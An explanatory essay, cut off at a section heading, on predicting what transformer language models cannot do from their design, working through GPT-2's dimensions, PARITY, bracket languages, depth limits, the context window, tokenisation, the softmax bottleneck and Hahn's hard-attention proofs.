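# Predicting what language models cannot do from the transformer architecture

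## GPT-2's design and what it means to derive a limit from it

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all large language models share one design, the transformer (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The design settles some things before training starts, such as how many steps of computation the model uses to predict the next word, so it seems possible to work out part of what a transformer cannot do from the design alone.

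Several papers from 2018 and 2019 suggested that transformers should fail at tasks that need sequential work, because they do not process their input in sequence. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, collected these suggestions, noted the lack of proofs and supplied the first ones. Few people could test for such limits directly on a large model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it withheld the full model over fears of misuse and released a much smaller version. It did not release the largest version until November. Until then, outsiders who wanted to know what the full GPT-2 could do had the published description, some samples and the smaller versions. An argument from the design could also cover larger models that nobody had built yet.

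### One forward pass

"GPT-2" here means the largest of the four versions in Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. That paper gives every size in the table below except the number of attention heads and the two figures that follow from the layout of a layer. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists 25 heads per layer, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists 1,200 for the whole network, which is 25 in each of the 48 layers.

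| Part of GPT-2 | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers (the depth) | 48 |
| Width (numbers in the vector at each position) | 1,600 |
| Attention heads per layer | 25 |
| Numbers each head works with | 64 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward network | 6,400 |
| Window (longest input) | 1,024 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens |

A forward pass is one run of the network from an input to a prediction. For the input "The keys to the cabinet", a good prediction would be "are" and a poor one would be "is".

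GPT-2's tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, the units the model works in. It starts from the 256 possible byte values and merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word usually ends up as one token and a rare string as several. Suppose each of the five words here is a single token. The network looks up each token in a learned table with 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. A token's row is the same wherever the token appears in the text, so the network adds one of 1,024 learned position vectors to it. The result is five vectors of 1,600 numbers each.

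These vectors now go through 48 layers, and each layer does two things to them. The first is attention, the only step in which information moves from one position to another. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ decides how much of the value at $j$ goes to $i$:

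$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

This is soft attention. An exponential is never zero, so every token up to position $i$ gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. The weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average. If all the scores in a full window are equal, each token contributes 1/1,024 of the result. The sums stop at $i$ because the mask lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, a head at "cabinet" could give most of its weight to "keys" and so pick up the information that the subject is plural.

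The outputs of the 25 heads pass through one more matrix, and the network adds the result to the existing vector. The second step is a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately with the same weights at every position. It expands the 1,600 numbers to 6,400, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks them back to 1,600 and again adds the result. Because both steps only add to the vector, the vector at a position is always the sum of its original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Layer normalisation, a rescaling operation, comes before each of the two steps and once more after the last layer.

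After layer 48, only the vector at the last position, "cabinet", is used to predict the next token. *interpreting GPT*, a blog post on GPT-2's internals, explains that the network reuses the table that turned tokens into vectors, this time in reverse. The network takes the dot product of the final vector with each of the table's 50,257 rows, which gives one score per token, and the softmax (the same exponentiate-and-normalise operation as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities. For "are" to get a higher probability than "is", the information that the subject was plural must have reached the last position by the end of layer 48.

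We can check these sizes by counting the parameters. Each layer has about 12 × 1,600² weights, a third of them in attention and the rest in the feed-forward network, so 48 layers have 1,474.6 million. The token table adds 80.4 million, the position table 1.6 million, and the remaining small terms about 1 million. The total is 1,557.6 million, which matches the 1,558 million that OpenAI later gave rather than the 1,542 million that Radford and colleagues printed.

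### Generating text, and the recurrent alternative

A forward pass ends with probabilities for one token. To produce a sentence, a surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A hundred tokens of output take a hundred passes. The claim that GPT-2 has only 48 layers to work with is therefore true of a single prediction but not of a paragraph, and much confusion about limits comes from failing to distinguish the two.

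Each pass can use only some of what earlier passes computed, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. When layer 10 processes "cabinet", it can use what the first nine layers computed for "keys". It cannot use what layers 10 to 48 computed for "keys", even though during generation the computer produced those results several passes ago and still has them in memory. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as the token that the program picked, and a choice among 50,257 options carries less than 16 bits. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers, depends on this route.

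The restriction looks wasteful, but it allows training to run in parallel. During training the whole text is already available, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for all 1,024 positions at once, then layer 2 for all of them, and so on. If layer 1 at one position needed the finished result from the position before, the positions would have to be computed one at a time. nostalgebraist thinks this parallelism probably accounts for most, and perhaps all, of the advantage of transformers over earlier designs.

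The main earlier design was the recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the state after it. Each update needs the one before, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 updates in a row. GPT-2 applies 48 layers in a row whether the text has five tokens or a thousand. Vaswani and colleagues listed this difference among the advantages of their design, since an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to the length. People who argue for limits start from the same fact and ask what a network loses when its number of sequential steps doesn't grow with its input. The recurrent network also has a weakness, because its state has to hold everything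 it will later need from the text, whereas an attention head can access any earlier token in the window directly.

### PARITY and the Dyck language

Theorists mostly use formal languages, rather than English, to study what the transformer cannot do. A formal language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises it if it can tell whether any given string is in the set.

PARITY is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. The string 1001 belongs to it and 10110, with three 1s, does not. The task is very easy for a recurrent network, which needs only one bit of state that flips at every 1 to handle a string of any length. It is hard for attention because changing any one bit, however far back, changes the answer, so a mechanism that averages over many positions, or looks at only a few, will struggle. Hahn connects the task to language through negation. In "it is not true that it is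 not true that the door is locked" the two negations cancel, and a third would reverse the meaning, so evaluating stacked negations requires working out whether their number is even. PARITY is also the simplest of a large family of languages that depend on counting in cycles, and a model class that cannot recognise it cannot recognise almost any of the others.

The Dyck language is the set of correctly nested bracket strings. With two types of bracket, it is called 2DYCK. The string `([])[]` is in 2DYCK, but `([)]` is not, although every bracket in it has a partner, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. With one type of bracket, a machine only needs to count the open brackets, checking that the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two types, it must store the whole sequence of open brackets in order, because each closing bracket has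 to match the most recent one still open. Computer scientists use a stack for this, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end.

English has the same structure in sentences such as "The report that the senator whom the lobbyist paid wrote vanished". The three nouns act as opening brackets, and the three verbs close them in reverse order: the lobbyist paid, the senator wrote, the report vanished. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1963 that one can obtain every context-free language, the kind that nested grammar rules generate, from a Dyck language by filtering it with a simpler language and relabelling the symbols. But the example sentence is already hard to follow, and Hahn points out that people cope badly with such nesting, so a model could fail on long bracket strings and still handle nearly every sentence people write.

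GPT-2 predicts tokens and does not sort strings into members and non-members of a language, so a theorist has to restate limits on classification as limits on prediction. Hahn did this by imagining a source of bit strings that may stop only when the number of 1s so far is even. A model that tracks parity will give the end-of-string symbol some probability after an even prefix and none after an odd one. A model that has lost track of parity must give it about the same probability in both cases, which makes its predictions measurably worse.

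### From a design to a prediction

To derive a limit, a researcher first defines a class of models by fixing the design and any assumptions about attention and precision, while leaving the weights open. The researcher then proves a bound, which is a property that every function in the class has, whatever the weights. The next step is to find a task that no function with that property can perform, and the last is to predict that a real system of this design will fail at it.

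Elhage and colleagues consider the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which turns a token into a vector and the vector directly into scores for the next token. No information moves between positions, so whatever the weights, the prediction depends only on the last token and, if the model has position vectors, on that token's position. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" end in the same token at the same position, so the model must give "are" the same probability after each, and likewise "is". If it has to choose between the two verbs on an equal mix of these sentences, it will be right exactly half the time. We can know this without training the model, and more data would not help. The argument fails with even one attention layer, because a head can then copy information from the noun, including whether it is plural, to the last position. GPT-2 has 48 such layers,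 and proving that a task is beyond all of them is much harder.

A correct proof does not by itself establish what a real model cannot do, partly because the proof is about an idealised model. Theorists often replace soft attention with hard attention, in which a head reads only the highest-scoring position or positions. They may also leave out layer normalisation or allow numbers of unlimited precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that such small choices can considerably change what a transformer can compute, and note that only soft attention is widely used in practice. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), traces many seemingly contradictory theorems to differences in these assumptions.

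For example, if numbers are stored at a fixed precision and the text is long enough, all the weights of a head that spreads its attention evenly will round down to zero. Many papers therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which real hardware does not do. Rounding to zero is hardly a problem for GPT-2, because its smallest even weight is 1/1,024, which ordinary number formats can store. How people use the model can matter more than its internals. A bound on one forward pass does not cover a model that generates intermediate text before answering, and Strobl and colleagues report that such steps vastly increase a transformer's power.

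Expressivity, what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, also differs from learnability, what training actually finds. If no weights can do a task, training cannot find weights that do, so a proven limit applies to every trained model in the class. But a proof that suitable weights exist is very little evidence that training will find them. A trained model's failure at a task also doesn't prove an architectural limit, because suitable weights may exist that the training run missed.

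The last gap, between very long inputs and ordinary ones, is in my view the easiest to overlook.

 

Most of the theorems are asymptotic. They show that any given transformer will fail once the input is long enough, but don't specify that length. Hahn notes that for any cap on input length, one can construct a transformer that recognises PARITY or 2DYCK perfectly within the cap, though the number of layers and heads, or the size of the weights, has to grow as the cap rises. GPT-2's context window caps its input at 1,024 tokens.

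Strobl and colleagues still defend the study of unbounded inputs, because once length has a maximum, every language is finite and the distinctions between easy and hard languages disappear. They also note that context windows keep growing, and that GPT-4 Turbo already took 128,000 tokens. They add that some of the theory seems to matter at modest lengths, since transformers in one set of experiments failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. But an asymptotic theorem rules out nothing at 50 bits, where suitable weights may well exist, so the failure could just as easily come from training. Predicting that GPT-2 will fail on a string that fits in its window requires a bound that still holds for a model with 48 layers, 25 heads and a width of 1,600.

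## Reading limits straight from the design: steps, window, tokens and output layer

Most of the early arguments had no such bound. Between 2018 and 2020, people usually took one number from the model's description, such as its 48 layers or its 1,024-token window, and reasoned informally about what a model with that number could not do. The argument from the number of layers applies most widely, but its usual version contains a mistake.

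### A fixed number of steps

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) gave an early and clear version of this argument in *Universal Transformers*. They concluded that a transformer with finite precision cannot be computationally universal, because its number of sequential steps depends only on its number of layers. A computationally universal system can simulate any computer program, given enough memory. Their conclusion is correct for a single forward pass, since a program may run for any number of steps and a network that always stops after 48 layers cannot simulate every program to the end.

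They illustrated this with a function that requires the computer to process each input element in sequence. However many layers a transformer has, it will fail on inputs with more elements than layers.

As stated, this claim is nearly true by definition, because it covers only functions that need one step per element, and the example doesn't include any. Readers will naturally think of tasks that people do one element at a time, such as counting or checking parity, but it is much less clear that those tasks require one step per element.

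Dehghani and colleagues proposed a remedy, the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of attention and feed-forward computation repeatedly, so the number of steps can grow with the input. Adaptive Computation Time, a halting mechanism that Alex Graves introduced for recurrent networks in 2016, lets the model stop earlier at some positions than at others. Dehghani's group trained several models to copy, reverse and add strings of 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 400. The table gives the share of output characters that each model got right.

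| Model | Copy | Reverse | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 45% | 66% | 8% |
| Standard transformer | 53% | 13% | 7% |
| Universal Transformer | 91% | 96% | 34% |

The extra steps probably don't explain the last row. The LSTM takes a step for every symbol, so it had ten times as many steps on the long strings as on the short ones, and it still failed. Copying also doesn't need many steps in a row, since an attention head can fetch the right symbol directly.

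A Universal Transformer that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to an ordinary transformer whose layers all have the same weights, as Dehghani and colleagues point out. An ordinary transformer of that depth could also have equal weights in all its layers, so if the fixed-step version does better, it's because it learns better, not because it can compute more.

Their results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fit this reading. The model with dynamic halting took 8.2 steps on average and reached a perplexity of 142 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Models with a similar but fixed number of steps did worse, reaching 202 with eight steps and 239 with nine. All these models were far shallower than GPT-2.

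### The longest path through one pass

The premise of the argument is still right, and we can make it exact. In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist describes the network as a program that writes to and reads from a series of memory blocks, one per layer, always in the same order. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$x_i^{(l)} = F_l\left(x_1^{(l-1)}, x_2^{(l-1)}, \ldots, x_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

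Each vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, at its own position or earlier ones. Each step of the computation therefore goes up exactly one layer and can also move to any later position. Any path from a token to the prediction has 48 steps, however long the text is.

A long jump takes no more layers than a short one, so information can get from position 1 to position 1,024 in a single layer. If GPT-2 instead passes a value from neighbour to neighbour, as a recurrent network does, each step uses up a layer, so a value that starts at position 1 gets no further than position 49.

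The same structure forces a trade-off, because each of the 48 layers can either process vectors before a head reads them or use what the head reads, but not both. A head in layer 40 reads vectors that 39 layers have processed, but only nine layers, including its own, remain to use what it reads. A head in layer 3 has 46 layers left but reads vectors that only two layers have processed.

A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but the longest chain of steps within one pass is still 48 layers. A full window involves 49,152 updates of a vector by a layer, against 240 for a five-token text. Training also encourages the model to do useful work at earlier positions, because corrections for errors in later predictions pass back to those positions through attention.

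### Parity in ten levels

The recurrent network's method computes the parity of 1,024 bits one bit at a time, which takes 1,024 steps. GPT-2 has only 48 layers, so it seems unable to compute this parity in one pass.

This does not follow, because there is a faster method. It splits the string into pairs and replaces each pair with 0 if its two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The new string is half as long and has the same parity, since 1s disappear only two at a time. The method repeats this step until one bit is left. The string 10110100 becomes 1010, then 11, then 0, so the original has an even number of 1s. Eight bits take three levels, and 1,024 bits take ten. For 1,024 bits, both methods need about a thousand operations, but the pairwise method does 512 of them at once at the first level.

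GPT-2's architecture could compute the parity of a 1,024-bit string in ten layers if each bit were a separate token. In the first layer, a head at every second position attends to the previous position, and the feed-forward network compares the two bits. In the second layer, a head at every fourth position attends two positions back, and the network compares the two results. The distance doubles with each layer, so in the tenth layer the head at position 1,024 attends to position 512, and the comparison gives the parity of the whole string.

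GPT-2's actual dimensions are large enough for this method. A head can find its target by matching ten-bit position codes, which fit easily in its 64-number vectors. Soft attention cannot give the target all of the weight, but if the target's score is 20 higher than every other score, the other 1,023 positions together get about two millionths of the weight, which the feed-forward network can ignore. Layer normalisation complicates the details but does not prevent the method from working. Some setting of GPT-2's weights therefore computes the parity of a full window and leaves 38 layers unused, though training may not find it.

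Counting the steps of one method can rule out only that method. To rule out the task, a theorist has to show that every method needs too many steps. This is much harder, because clever methods often differ from the ones people use by hand.

Pairwise combination works whenever the grouping doesn't affect the result, as with adding numbers or finding the largest in a list. It also works for any machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string from left to right. Each symbol maps every state the machine might be in to a next state, and two consecutive maps combine into one. A 1,024-symbol string again takes ten levels, although a machine with many states may need a wider network.

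The number of levels grows with the input, though very slowly, which agrees with Hahn's point that a transformer may need more layers for longer PARITY strings. With 48 levels the method would cover about 281 trillion bits, but the heads would become unable to pick out a single position at much shorter lengths.

Other tasks look much harder to do in parallel. Suppose the model has to scramble a number with some complicated function, then scramble the result, and so on 1,024 times. There is no obvious way to start the second half before finishing the first. This makes a step-count argument much more plausible, but it doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

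### Depth and deliberation

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and the fixed number of steps became part of a much broader argument, offered with very low confidence, that transformers might never reach general intelligence, however large they became.

People often understand something by searching for an explanation that fits. Someone may look at a picture for a minute before seeing the camouflaged animal in it, or stare at line 12 of a program until they notice the syntax error. A longer search gives a better result, and a person can keep looking. A transformer may learn to imitate this kind of search, with each layer doing something like one round of it. But the search ends when the layers run out, so a network that has learned to imitate the first tenth of a second of human thought can't continue to the second tenth.

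The argument originally rested on a broader claim about all deep neural networks, that some algorithms cannot be built from matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions without an exorbitant amount of computation. The example was Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. A generic network emulating it might be a million times slower than code written for the purpose.

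Critics replied that researchers had already built tree search into neural networks, in a system called TreeQN, and that the network inside MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays very well even with the search turned off. After this exchange, the claim was narrowed to the idea that any particular architecture, such as the GPT-style transformer, can do some kinds of processing only with exorbitant resources.

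The narrower claim is probably true, but it implies much less. It would also be true of the human brain, which is extremely slow at multiplying matrices. Showing a limit on intelligence requires showing that intelligence needs one of the kinds of processing the architecture does inefficiently, and the argument only makes this seem plausible.

The point about layers is stronger, but it partly repeats the mistake about parity. A fixed depth limits the number of rounds in a search, not the number of possibilities in each round, and a wide network can evaluate many at once. The limit matters when each round has to build on the result of the last. Even then, it applies to a single forward pass, and since 2020 developers have trained models to reason in writing over thousands of passes.

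The limit from fixed depth applies to any network with a fixed stack of layers, not just transformers. Designers can remove it by looping the layers, as the Universal Transformer does. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) repeats the theoretical argument that a flexible number of steps makes a model more expressive than a fixed depth does. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), several lines of research returned to the idea in 2025 and 2026, after a period in which users of the design often left out its adaptive halting.

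Letting a model loop for more steps does not ensure that it uses them well. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a Universal Transformer with learned halting, which means that the model sets its own number of steps. The task was to decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another, and some of the test problems needed longer routes than any in training. The number of steps barely grew with the length of the route, and from eight links onwards the model did no better than chance. Setting the number of steps from outside fixed the problem.

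### The context window

The argument from the window is simpler and, for GPT-2, conclusive. If two texts end in the same 1,024 tokens, the network must make the same prediction for both, whatever its weights. If a novel names the murderer's hometown only in the first chapter, GPT-2 cannot use that fact in the last. When GPT-2 writes a long text, it can still use a detail from the beginning only if it keeps mentioning it.

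The table of position vectors and the amount of computation both limit the length of the window. The layers apply the same weights at every position and would work on a longer text, but the table has 1,024 rows, so it has no entry for position 1,025. Vaswani and colleagues had instead used a formula of sines and cosines, which gives a vector for any position. The computation grows faster than the window. In a full window, each head compares 524,800 pairs of positions, so the 1,200 heads compute about 630 million scores, and doubling the window roughly quadruples that number.

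Both obstacles can be worked around, and GPT-4 Turbo's window was already 125 times as long as GPT-2's. The harder problem is getting a model to use a long text well. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, then tested them on documents of 16,000 tokens. They adjusted the standard full-attention model's position encoding for the longer input, but its predictions still became very poor beyond the training length.

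They also hid a seven-digit number in filler text of between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens and asked the models to retrieve it. The full-attention model succeeded about half the time. A model that uses less compute, and whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens in each layer, succeeded 14% of the time. Information can travel further than 256 tokens in such a model because each layer can pass it further along, but this one had evidently not learned to do that reliably. Godey and Artzi then trained a version of it with an extra output component that can copy a token from any earlier position, and this version succeeded 99% of the time.

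The hard cut-off at 1,024 tokens was specific to GPT-2. Current models have a less absolute problem using distant text, and its severity depends on their training and components. A proof that a model cannot use text beyond a certain distance depends on the length of that model's window, so it doesn't apply to a later model with a longer one.

According to a related argument from 2020, a model can pick up a new concept from an explanation in its prompt but loses it once the text leaves the window, because the explanation changes only the vectors in that pass, not the weights. To learn the concept permanently, the model would have to be trained on it many times, whereas a person might need only one good explanation. Companies do freeze their models' weights after training, but the transformer design doesn't require it. The need for repetition depends on how efficiently training works, which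 we can't determine from the design alone.

### The tokeniser

GPT-2's first layer receives the token for "cabinet" as a row of 1,600 numbers, not as the letters c-a-b-i-n-e-t. Critics of the tokeniser argued in 2020 that this encoding needlessly harms performance on a range of tasks, including spelling, rhyme and arithmetic.

Spelling is the easiest case to follow. The tokeniser hides the letters in each token, so the model has to infer them from indirect evidence in order to count the letters in a word or write a poem whose lines begin with given letters. Rhyme is harder still, because words such as "though" and "cough" look alike but sound different. Even a model that took letters as input would have to learn pronunciation from text.

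Tokenisation causes trouble for arithmetic because it splits numbers irregularly. As nostalgebraist notes in *bpe blues*, GPT-2's tokeniser has no special rules for English features such as capital letters or word endings, and it has none for numbers either. A follow-up post, *bpe blues +*, reports that about 2% of four-digit numbers are a single token, 95.7% are two tokens and 2.4% are three. The two-token numbers do not all split in the same place. The first number to split into three is 4761, which becomes 4, 76 and 1. The next is 4791, followed by 4861, 4862 and 4863.

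Adding numbers in columns depends on the digits lining up, but GPT-2 has to learn that the token 76 in 4761 is worth 760, and that the tokeniser splits most neighbouring numbers differently. nostalgebraist thought this made arithmetic look harder, but was unsure how much it mattered, because the tokeniser had looked just as limiting for words and GPT models had handled words very well.

That doubt was justified, because a model can learn how its tokens are spelled. If a token has six letters on average, a list of every token's spelling takes about 1.4 million bits, which is tiny next to GPT-2's 1.56 billion parameters. The training data also contains evidence of spelling, in typing errors, dictionaries, and rare words that the tokeniser breaks into smaller pieces. The tokeniser makes some facts harder to learn, but a large enough model with enough text can learn them.

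Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the text encoders that image generators use to process prompts. *The "spelling miracle"*, a post on GPT-3's spelling abilities, quotes their result that, with sufficient scale, models without direct access to characters still infer spelling reliably from web text. The smaller encoders that image generators used at the time lacked basic spelling knowledge, so the tokeniser seemed to impose a limit that larger models overcame.

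The tokeniser is also the easiest part of the system to replace. It is a separate program that runs before the network, and a transformer can work with any set of units, including single bytes. But text split into bytes takes up more of the window. In English, 1,024 bytes hold fewer than 200 words, while 1,024 of GPT-2's tokens hold several hundred. For this reason, developers have mostly kept multi-letter tokens and adjusted them where that helped. OpenAI changed its tokeniser for Codex, a model for writing programs, so that code would take fewer tokens.

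### The output layer

At the other end of the network, the output layer computes 50,257 scores from only 1,600 numbers, which limits how it can rank the tokens. Suppose the final vector had only one number, $h$, and the vocabulary had three tokens, whose rows in the table were 2 for "is", 0.5 for "was" and −1 for "are". The scores are then $2h$, $0.5h$ and $-h$. If $h$ is positive, "is" scores highest and "are" lowest, and if $h$ is negative, the order reverses. The other four orders never occur, and "was" can never outscore both other tokens, however good the rest of the network is.

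Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out the general version. Imagine a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, in which each cell holds the score that the model gives to that token in that context. If the final vectors form a matrix $H$ and the token vectors a matrix $W$, the table is

$$L = HW^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(L) \le d$$

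where $d$ is the width. The rank of a table is the number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. For GPT-2 it is at most 1,600, although the table has 50,257 columns. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by one, to 1,601. So if the true log-probabilities of English form a table of higher rank than that, GPT-2 must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. More layers would not help.

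This is a theorem, and it holds at real sizes, not only for very long inputs. Its weak point is the premise that natural language has high rank. Yang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and said that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove. They argued for it informally. The word "north" often precedes "Korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could combine to produce all such variation.

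They also tested an alternative output layer, the mixture of softmaxes, which removes the cap on rank by computing several probability distributions and averaging them. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, it lowered the perplexity of a leading recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement shows that a different output layer can help, but it is weaker evidence that removing the cap was the reason.

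Izzo (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, and counted which tokens followed each of them. Izzo then fitted the best table of rank 2,560, the width of one of the Pythia models, with no other restriction. The table matched the counts much more closely than even the largest fully trained models did, so most of the models' error, at least on this sample, did not come from the cap on rank. The sample was small, however. Pythia made around 300 billion predictions in training, and a table with that many rows might not fit as closely at the same rank.

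Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved that a narrow output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, even if its weights are random. The narrow layer therefore mainly distorts the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which matter less to someone who wants a good next word.

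*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision and for any vocabulary. This works if the tokens are points around a circle, each the furthest point in its own direction. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens on the circle, the scores of two neighbours would differ by about eight parts in a billion when the hidden vector points straight at one of them, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic resolves only about 60 parts in a billion. No practical model could work that way, so expressivity results need to be checked against real sizes too. GPT-2's other 1,598 dimensions give the tokens enough room.

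### Tokens that can never come first

In the toy example, "was" could never win because its number lay between the other two. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the same for any width. Each token is a point in space, and the convex hull is the shape formed by stretching a tight skin around all the points. If a token lies strictly inside the hull, it can never be the model's top choice, because whichever way the final vector points, some token on the skin lies further in that direction and gets a higher score.

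They looked for such tokens in small recurrent models with widths of 50, 100 and 200. They used an approximate method because exact methods became far too slow above about ten dimensions. In the simpler of their two model types, this method classified 6,155 words as interior at width 50 and 2,064 at width 200. The highest probability that the width-200 model ever gave a word averaged 0.1% for the 500 interior words that did best, compared with 99% for the best 500 of the other words.

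The theorem describes what happens to a token inside the hull, but it doesn't establish that any token is there. The circle shows that with a width of two or more, all the tokens can lie on the hull at once. An unreachable token is therefore a possible defect in a particular trained model, not a limit of the architecture, and checking for one requires looking at that model's weights.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, did this for 150 models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for a final vector that would make it win, starting from the token's own row in the table. If the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a vector or proves that none exists.

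None of the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2, had any unreachable tokens, and the quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens. All 13 came from one collection and had a width of 512. Nearly all the affected tokens were stray characters or fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and found no unreachable tokens in either.

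Width explains much of this. Grivas and colleagues also tried random weights with 10,000 tokens, and they no longer expected unreachable tokens once the width passed about 30, because in high dimensions almost every point in a random set lies on the outside of the set. Demeter and colleagues had seen the effect shrink as their models got wider. They thought larger vocabularies might partly cancel this out, but that doesn't seem to happen in the language models people use.

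If every token passes the check, then for each one there is some vector that would make it the most probable, but the layers below the output layer may never produce that vector. The check also covers only the top choice, and a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can pick one that never ranks first.

### What the narrow output does to training

The output layer may do more harm during training than afterwards. Training sends corrections backwards through the network, starting at the output with one number for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 in GPT-2's case. Only the part of the correction that fits into 1,600 dimensions reaches the layers below. Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the correction's size disappears at this point in five model families, including GPT-2. This figure alone does not show how much slower training becomes, because a correction's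 size does not measure its usefulness.

They trained eight versions of a model with about two billion parameters, identical except for the rank of the output layer, which they varied from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank version reached the final error of the lowest-rank version with a sixteenth of the training data.

They also invented a trivial language in which each text is one symbol repeated over and over. For any vocabulary size, some setting of the weights predicts it almost perfectly. Their model learned the language easily with about 1,000 symbols. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though it saw each symbol around 300 times. On this evidence, the argument that began in 2017 about what models can express is now mainly about what they can learn.

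Any language model that turns a narrow vector into scores for a large vocabulary has this restriction, whether or not it is a transformer. Yang and colleagues and Demeter and colleagues both found their effects in recurrent networks. Most models in 2026 still work this way, but the output layer can be replaced. The copying component from the retrieval test is a second output layer alongside the usual one, and Godey and Artzi designed it partly to give corrections another route into the network. In a full-attention model with 1.7 billion parameters, it added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the computation. The model then reached the standard version's final error 1.25 times as fast and also got better at predicting tokens that it did not copy.

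## Proving a limit from attention: parity and brackets

Counting layers could not show that PARITY is beyond GPT-2, because the pairwise method needs only ten layers. In a paper posted online in June 2019 and published in a journal in 2020, Hahn instead based the argument on attention and the fact that PARITY depends on every bit. Hahn proved that a network with hard attention can be made to ignore nearly all the bits of a long string, and therefore gives wrong answers. For soft attention, which GPT-2 uses, Hahn proved only that the effect of each bit shrinks as the text grows. This turned out not to rule out a transformer that always computes PARITY correctly.

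### Capturing a head

In Hahn's version of hard attention, a head reads only the position with the highest score, and if several positions tie, it reads the first of them. Take a string of bits and one head in the first layer. A position's score depends on where it is and on whether its bit is 0 or 1, so each position has two possible scores. Suppose position 3 scores 5 if its bit is 1, and no other position can score more than 4. Setting bit 3 to 1 then settles what the head reads, whatever the other bits are. (The scores also depend on the bit at the head's own position, so it may take two fixed bits to capture the head, one for each value of that bit.)

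An input restriction fixes some input bits and leaves the rest free. Furst, Saxe and Sipser used restrictions in 1984 to prove that certain shallow logic circuits of moderate size cannot compute parity. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a sharper version of their theorem with a computer-checked proof. Hahn needed a new way to find the restriction because the circuit proofs did not seem to extend to networks that compute with real numbers.

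There are too many heads to fix a separate bit of the string for each one. With 25 heads at each of 1,000 positions, the first layer has 25,000 heads, but the string has only 1,000 bits.

Hahn solves this by listing, for each head, the $k$ positions that could score highest. If many heads have the same position on their lists, fixing that one position captures all of them. The lists of the remaining heads overlap little, and for these heads the proof fixes a small share of the bits at random. A head is captured as soon as one position on its list is fixed to the value that gives it its highest score, because no position further down the list can then score higher. If the proof fixes a tenth of the bits, each listed position has a 5% chance of being fixed to the right value. With 200 positions on the list, the chance that none of them is fixed to the right value is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1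 in 28,500.

With 25,000 heads, a random draw could easily still miss one, and the problem gets worse as the string grows. Hahn therefore uses the Lovász local lemma, a theorem in probability which shows that some outcome avoids many unlikely events at once, provided each event depends on only a few of the others. So some choice of fixed bits works for every head in the layer, and each head's output then depends on only a limited number of positions.

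### Removing the layers

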